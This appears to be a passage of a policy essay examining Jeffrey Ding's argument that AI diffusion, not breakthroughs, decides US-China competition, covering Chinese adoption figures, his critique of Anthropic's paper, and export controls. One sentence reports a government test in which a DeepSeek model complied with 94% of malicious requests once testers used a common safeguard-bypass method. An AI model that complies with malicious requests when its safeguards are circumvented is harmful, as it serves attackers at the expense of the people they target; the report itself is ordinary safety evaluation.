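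The count measures the breadth of elite research better than it measures the training of average engineers. A teacher who has never published at a leading conference may still be able to show students how to install a defect-detection system in a factory. A university with one published researcher also counts the same as one with a hundred, regardless of how many students each teaches. The ratio of more than five to one probably reflects a real American advantage in 2020, but it doesn't show how many competent engineers either country produced.

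Other evidence on education bears more directly on the theory. Ding reported that between 2015 and 2019, researchers in American companies and universities wrote more than twice as many AI papers together as their Chinese counterparts. In 2018 China spent a smaller share of its national income on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa. At the same hearing, the Stanford economist Scott Rozelle said that only three in ten people in China's labor force had ever attended high school, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. That is a serious obstacle to long-term growth, but it is weak evidence about the supply of AI engineers, who come from the educated minority.

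Ding acknowledged that China was trying to catch up. Its education ministry approved an undergraduate major in AI in 2018, and universities around the country quickly adopted it. In 2023, he thought it was too early to judge the results.

Language models may also have made the supply of specialized engineers less important. A company that wanted to use machine learning in 2018 usually needed someone to build and train a model. Now its employees can type requests into an existing model, or ask it to write the software that connects it to the company's records. They still need skill, but more of that skill may be ordinary knowledge of the business, which counts of conference papers and AI majors don't measure.

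### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Chinese people have taken up generative AI quickly. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), citing the official China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), reports that 602 million people in China used generative AI by December 2025. That was up 141.7% from a year earlier, which implies about 249 million users at the end of 2024. The adoption rate rose by 25.2 percentage points to 42.8%.

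The 42.8% rate is hard to compare directly with an American one because it is a share of China's whole population, including small children and the fifth of people who are not online. The same 602 million people make up about 54% of China's internet users. A survey of American adults or employees leaves out many of the people least likely to use AI, so it would produce a higher rate than CNNIC's even if people in the two countries had identical habits. Surveys also differ in whether they count people who have tried a chatbot once or only regular users.

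The user count is strong evidence that Chinese consumers are not slow to adopt AI, but it is weaker evidence against Ding's argument. He granted in 2023 that China was good at spreading consumer technology such as mobile payments. His theory is about productivity, which depends mostly on what happens at work.

Anna Puglisi, a biotechnology specialist who testified beside Ding, was less pessimistic about China and wanted to judge it industry by industry. She told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that long-term state planning had helped China with 5G mobile networks. She thought China also did well in fields such as biotechnology and advanced batteries, where there was little older industry to displace. Hospitals around the world had come to depend on Chinese companies for services such as gene sequencing. Her examples show that China can deploy a technology at scale when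 the state makes it a priority, but each concerns one industry, and a general-purpose technology has to spread through nearly every industry.

The Chinese government is now attempting that with AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It aims for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan addresses the weakness Ding described, and it makes his old complaint that governments focus only on invention less true of China. But like the 2017 plan, it only sets targets, and these are so loosely defined that a household with a new phone might count as much as a factory that has reorganized its production.

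Accounts of how far Chinese businesses have adopted AI differ widely. CNNIC's *The 56th Statistical Report on China's Internet Development* (2025) describes generative AI in its preface as already in wide use across all industries. Jinduan puts business adoption at no more than 15%, without citing a source. Ding told senators in 2023 that China had a large "implementation gap" in making language models cheap enough for small and medium-sized businesses, though he called that finding preliminary. He added that American companies had a cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Companies usually access AI models through the cloud, so this gap would have slowed AI adoption in China. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download have since lowered the cost of using AI.

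Ding's case for a deficit in business technology was reasonable in 2023, although much of his data was already several years old. Nobody has shown that the same deficit exists for AI in 2026. To find out, researchers would have to ask similar companies in both countries the same questions, including whether they have changed how they work and whether they produce more as a result. Many surveys would count a company as an adopter if a few employees use a chatbot, even though it may be no more productive than before.

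## Is there a race, and of what kind?

People who speak of an "AI race" may mean any of three contests. In a military arms race, two countries build weapons against each other, and each becomes safer only by making the other less safe. In what Ding calls an innovation sprint, they compete over a few years to build AGI first, and the winner keeps its lead permanently. In what he calls a diffusion marathon, they spend decades spreading AI through their economies, with no fixed end point. A general who wants better drones than China's is in an arms race whether or not AGI is ever built. A hospital manager who wants AI to read X-rays is part of the diffusion marathon, and Ding thinks decisions like hers, repeated across a whole economy, will matter most.

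Ding accepts that the United States and China compete. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he wrote that the United States was "well positioned to win" the race to diffuse AI. But he rejects the idea that this race has a finish line or will be decided soon. Without a finish line, winning can only mean staying ahead for a long time, yet he still uses more of the race vocabulary than his criticism of it would suggest.

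### From arms race to marathon

Ding criticized the arms race idea as early as 2018 in "Beyond the AI Arms Race," a Foreign Affairs article he wrote with Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner. The subtitle refers to "the Dangers of Zero-Sum Thinking." A contest is zero-sum when one side can gain only what the other loses. Competition over missiles comes close to that, but most uses of AI do not. If a laboratory in Shanghai finds a better way to detect tumors, patients in Ohio can benefit too.

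Others soon made similar arguments. Nextgov's *Don’t Call It an ‘Arms Race’* (2019) pointed out that Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms and that American firms relied on Chinese manufacturing. In an essay covered by HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on A.I*, Justin Sherman objected that the phrase "arms race" treats AI as a single thing, which is also Ding's AI abstraction problem. Pascal and Hwang (2019) preferred a mix of competition and cooperation.

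The point about business ties has weakened since it was made. Nextgov's examples included Baidu's membership in the Partnership on AI, a US-based safety consortium, which Baidu left in 2020. Trade also doesn't rule out an arms race. Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 while building battleships against each other. Some of today's competition is clearly military. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. "Arms race" is a fair description of this military competition, but it is misleading when applied to the rest.

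By 2025 Ding was more concerned with the sprint. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argued that the United States was training for the wrong race, and he spent most of the paper on how it should carry out a national strategy for AI diffusion. He explained his reasoning in an interview, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026). Many people in American national security circles, he said, believe in the sprint and expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. He quoted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, on AGI with "God-like powers." His own argument has four steps:

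1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.
2. Such technologies raise productivity across an economy only after a long delay.
3. In the long run, a country's military and political influence depends on sustained economic growth.
4. The country that spreads AI most widely will therefore gain more power than the one that makes the next breakthrough, and the United States should prepare for that contest.

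Ding uses electricity as his example of the delay between a technology's invention and its effect on productivity. He said that American productivity rose only about four decades after the first dynamo because other inventions, such as steam turbines, had to come first. He also said that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. He had put the conclusion more bluntly at the Commission's 2023 hearing, saying, "It doesn't matter much which state produces the first ChatGPT," according to the news report *China’s unequal education system holding back its economy despite ambitions*.

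The conclusion doesn't quite follow. It also requires that no country can gain a decisive advantage before the slow economic effects arrive, and Ding's theory can't establish that. Ding told the Commission in February 2023, and repeated to senators that September, that his analysis has "less bearing" on military power, prestige and control over supply chains, where it may be right to put innovation first. He added that an army can field an advanced weapon quickly but adopt it slowly throughout its branches. That is true, but people who believe in a sprint worry above all about military power, so by Ding's own account his analysis has less bearing on much of what they fear.

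China's government may already share Ding's view that the competition is a marathon. War on the Rocks says Chinese policy arguably endorses this view, and finds little public evidence that Chinese leaders regard an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. People who accept the marathon view can still disagree about who is ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment matters most, but concludes that China may be years ahead, based on its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

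### Anthropic's assumptions

Ding's sharpest criticism of the idea that the AI race is a sprint is ChinAI #360, his reply to Anthropic's paper about 2028. Ding, who led prayer meetings as an evangelical student, compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded.

Two of them are about time. Anthropic expects transformative AI, meaning systems smarter than almost all people at almost everything, to arrive by 2028, and infers that governments have little time to shape the competition. Ding pointed out that in January 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted 2026 or 2027. Ding had heard people predict AGI within two years ever since he entered the field in 2017. That is a good reason to distrust the date but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, because models improved enormously over those years, and a forecast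 can be too early several times before it comes true. Ding also cited Acts 1:7, in which Jesus tells the apostles that it is not for them to know the time, but by that standard Ding can't know that AI will need a decade or more either.

Anthropic claimed that an army can field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding answered that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies had spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics and less through striking new weapons. He added that Anthropic's source for "weeks" was a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that there was a lot of evidence of hype about AI in drones. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because an army can send new targeting software to its existing drones quickly but needs years to reorganize its supply system around AI. The longer a war lasted,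 the more the reorganization would matter relative to quick software updates.

Ding next wrote that Anthropic assumes China will win on adoption if its models are close to America's. In response, he cited China's lag in cloud computing and a forthcoming paper in which he finds that China is well behind the United States at using the same technology, facilities and staff for military and civilian purposes. His claim that his research "thoroughly debunks" the assumption is too strong, because much of his data on Chinese adoption is older than the current models. He also overstated Anthropic's position. In the company's paper, rapid Chinese adoption is part of the worse of two hypothetical scenarios, not a forecast.

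Ding also criticized the idea that there are only two futures to choose from. He agreed that AI surveillance is a real concern, but he doubted that competitive Chinese models would entrench repression around the world. He quoted the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think such fears repeat the mistake behind the old American hope that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. He also thinks nobody can neatly separate an American AI industry from a Chinese one, because American companies already offer products that run on Chinese models.

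On security, Ding saw "some validity" in Anthropic's warning that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos, the Chinese state would have had first use of it, because Chinese rules might oblige laboratories to tell the government about software flaws they find. But the rules are vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be, and he wasn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. On distillation, he mostly questioned Anthropic's standing to complain.

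Ding last disputed the claim that a close race makes companies and governments less careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions, but not that a larger American lead would make anyone more careful. Ding's counter-evidence is no better. He quoted a paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding teams to a race sometimes makes it safer, but that result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the leader's advantage. He was more persuasive when he noted that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it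 wants.

One reader, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, commented that Ding had not taken the prospect of very rapid AI improvement seriously. "One sentence aside," the reader wrote, Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The reader was right that Ding had not taken rapid improvement seriously, although Ding had given recursive self-improvement a paragraph. He described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop," and their main job became designing the environments and feedback loops in which AI agents worked. Ding inferred that a whole economy or army would need a long time to make such changes. But recursive self-improvement would require only a few laboratories to reorganize their own work, and OpenAI's engineers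 had begun to do that.

### How long the delay might last

Some uses of AI require neither the rearranged factories nor the new skills that delayed electricity's benefits. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Ding read the Firefox team's account as a sign that many of its systems were already fairly secure. Either way, the organization put a new capability to use within weeks, though this was an easy case because it already employed engineers to fix bugs.

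In the roundtable with Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen asked more generally whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its own "self-replication" becomes the main driver of diffusion. If AI systems could do the adaptation work that Ding's theory assigns to engineers, a country with too few engineers could make up for the shortage with chips and electricity. The United States would then benefit less from its broader base of trained people and more from its larger supply of chips.

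A lead in AGI might also decide a military contest before the economic effects appear. JPMorganChase warns that the gap between a technical milestone and its geopolitical effect is closing faster than governments are prepared for. But the bank also expects China to develop comparable technology, which counts against a permanent lead. The United States was the only nuclear power for just four years. AGI could be different if the leader used it to improve its own AI faster than a rival could follow, but there is no historical case that would settle whether this is possible.

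The economic evidence so far fits Ding's theory. AI capabilities have grown much faster than most companies' profits from them. Most companies in the McKinsey report he cited in 2025 had seen no material gain in earnings from generative AI, yet by the following spring Anthropic had Mythos Preview. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* argues that the heavy American investment in AI will pay off only if the rest of the economy creates enough demand for AI quickly enough.

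But a few years of small effects are consistent with a delay of either ten years or forty. How much of the delay remains also depends on when the count starts. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT would end in 2062, while forty years from the first AI research of the 1950s ended in the 1990s. And a government need not be sure of a short timetable to prepare for one. If it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AGI will soon decide the balance of power, it could reasonably take some precautions, provided they wouldn't do too much damage if that didn't happen.

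### What Ding wants Washington to do

Ding's first advice to both the Commission and the Senate committee in 2023 was to keep calm. He said leaving policy alone is sometimes defensible, because even popular measures can backfire. He also repeated to the senators his argument that fear of China should not delay sensible AI rules.

He then asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which from 1972 to 1995 had helped provide the kind of balanced assessment he thought was missing. As an example of the imbalance, he cited the Commission's own 2022 report to Congress, which used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice.

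He also recommended that the government spend more on spreading technology, by supporting community colleges that train AI workers and technology centers and field services that help small businesses adopt AI. The United States already has organizations that could do some of this. NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* lists the Cooperative Extension System, small business development centers, libraries and community colleges, but finds that they lack the staff, training and money to take on AI. Congress could therefore start by funding them properly, without creating new agencies.

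Drezner doubted that politicians would act on such advice. If Ding is right, shifts in power begin decades before they show, which is further ahead than even far-sighted policymakers have reason to look. Ding said the workforce programs in the CHIPS and Science Act were the right kind of long-term investment, if the government fully carries them out. He added that leaders could at least avoid "self-destructive actions," such as shutting out the Chinese students who enlarge America's pool of AI engineers. Beyond that, he said, putting his findings into practice was the politicians' job. The student example answers Drezner well, because a student admitted now could be working in the United States as an engineer within a few years. Some students will take their skills home, however, which reduces the benefit.

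In its AI plan, the Trump administration names slow adoption as the main bottleneck, which is close to Ding's view. But he told the South China Morning Post that the plan was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, because the administration had done far more to damage than to help America's long-run ability to spread AI.

Ding's doubts about export controls follow from his view of how long AI will take to shift the balance of power. Transformer traces the Biden administration's strategy of using chips as a chokepoint to the belief that America had to reach AGI first. Ding warns that the controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and push supply chains out of reach of future controls. These effects would come too late to matter if AI decided the balance of power within two years, but if it took a decade or more, China would have time to find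 substitutes and the United States would have used up its leverage early.

The best case for the controls begins with America's advantage in computing power. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%, according to Foreign Affairs. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic answers the worry that the controls push China toward self-sufficiency by noting that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the controls. China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Ding's own research supports the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on American chips. Of the Chinese language models he reviewed for his 2023 study, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three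 used Chinese ones.

The controls could matter in a marathon too. Companies need chips both to train models and to run them for customers, so a shortage would slow adoption across China's economy. This argument is better than the one from AGI because it doesn't depend on anything happening by 2028.

The controls do not fully block Chinese access to restricted chips, however. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The rules allow this because they cover chip sales but not remote access. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the controls can still work if the United States stops large-scale smuggling and prevents Huawei and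 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative.

Holding Huawei and SMIC back for a decade would be much harder than for two years. The projected fall from 4% to 2% is also relative to a rival that is growing very fast, so Huawei's output could rise while its share halves. The ratio between the two countries matters most in a sprint, but in a marathon China needs enough chips to run good models in its factories and offices, and it could have enough while still far behind Nvidia. The case for export controls is therefore strongest for the next few years and weakens the longer the competition lasts.
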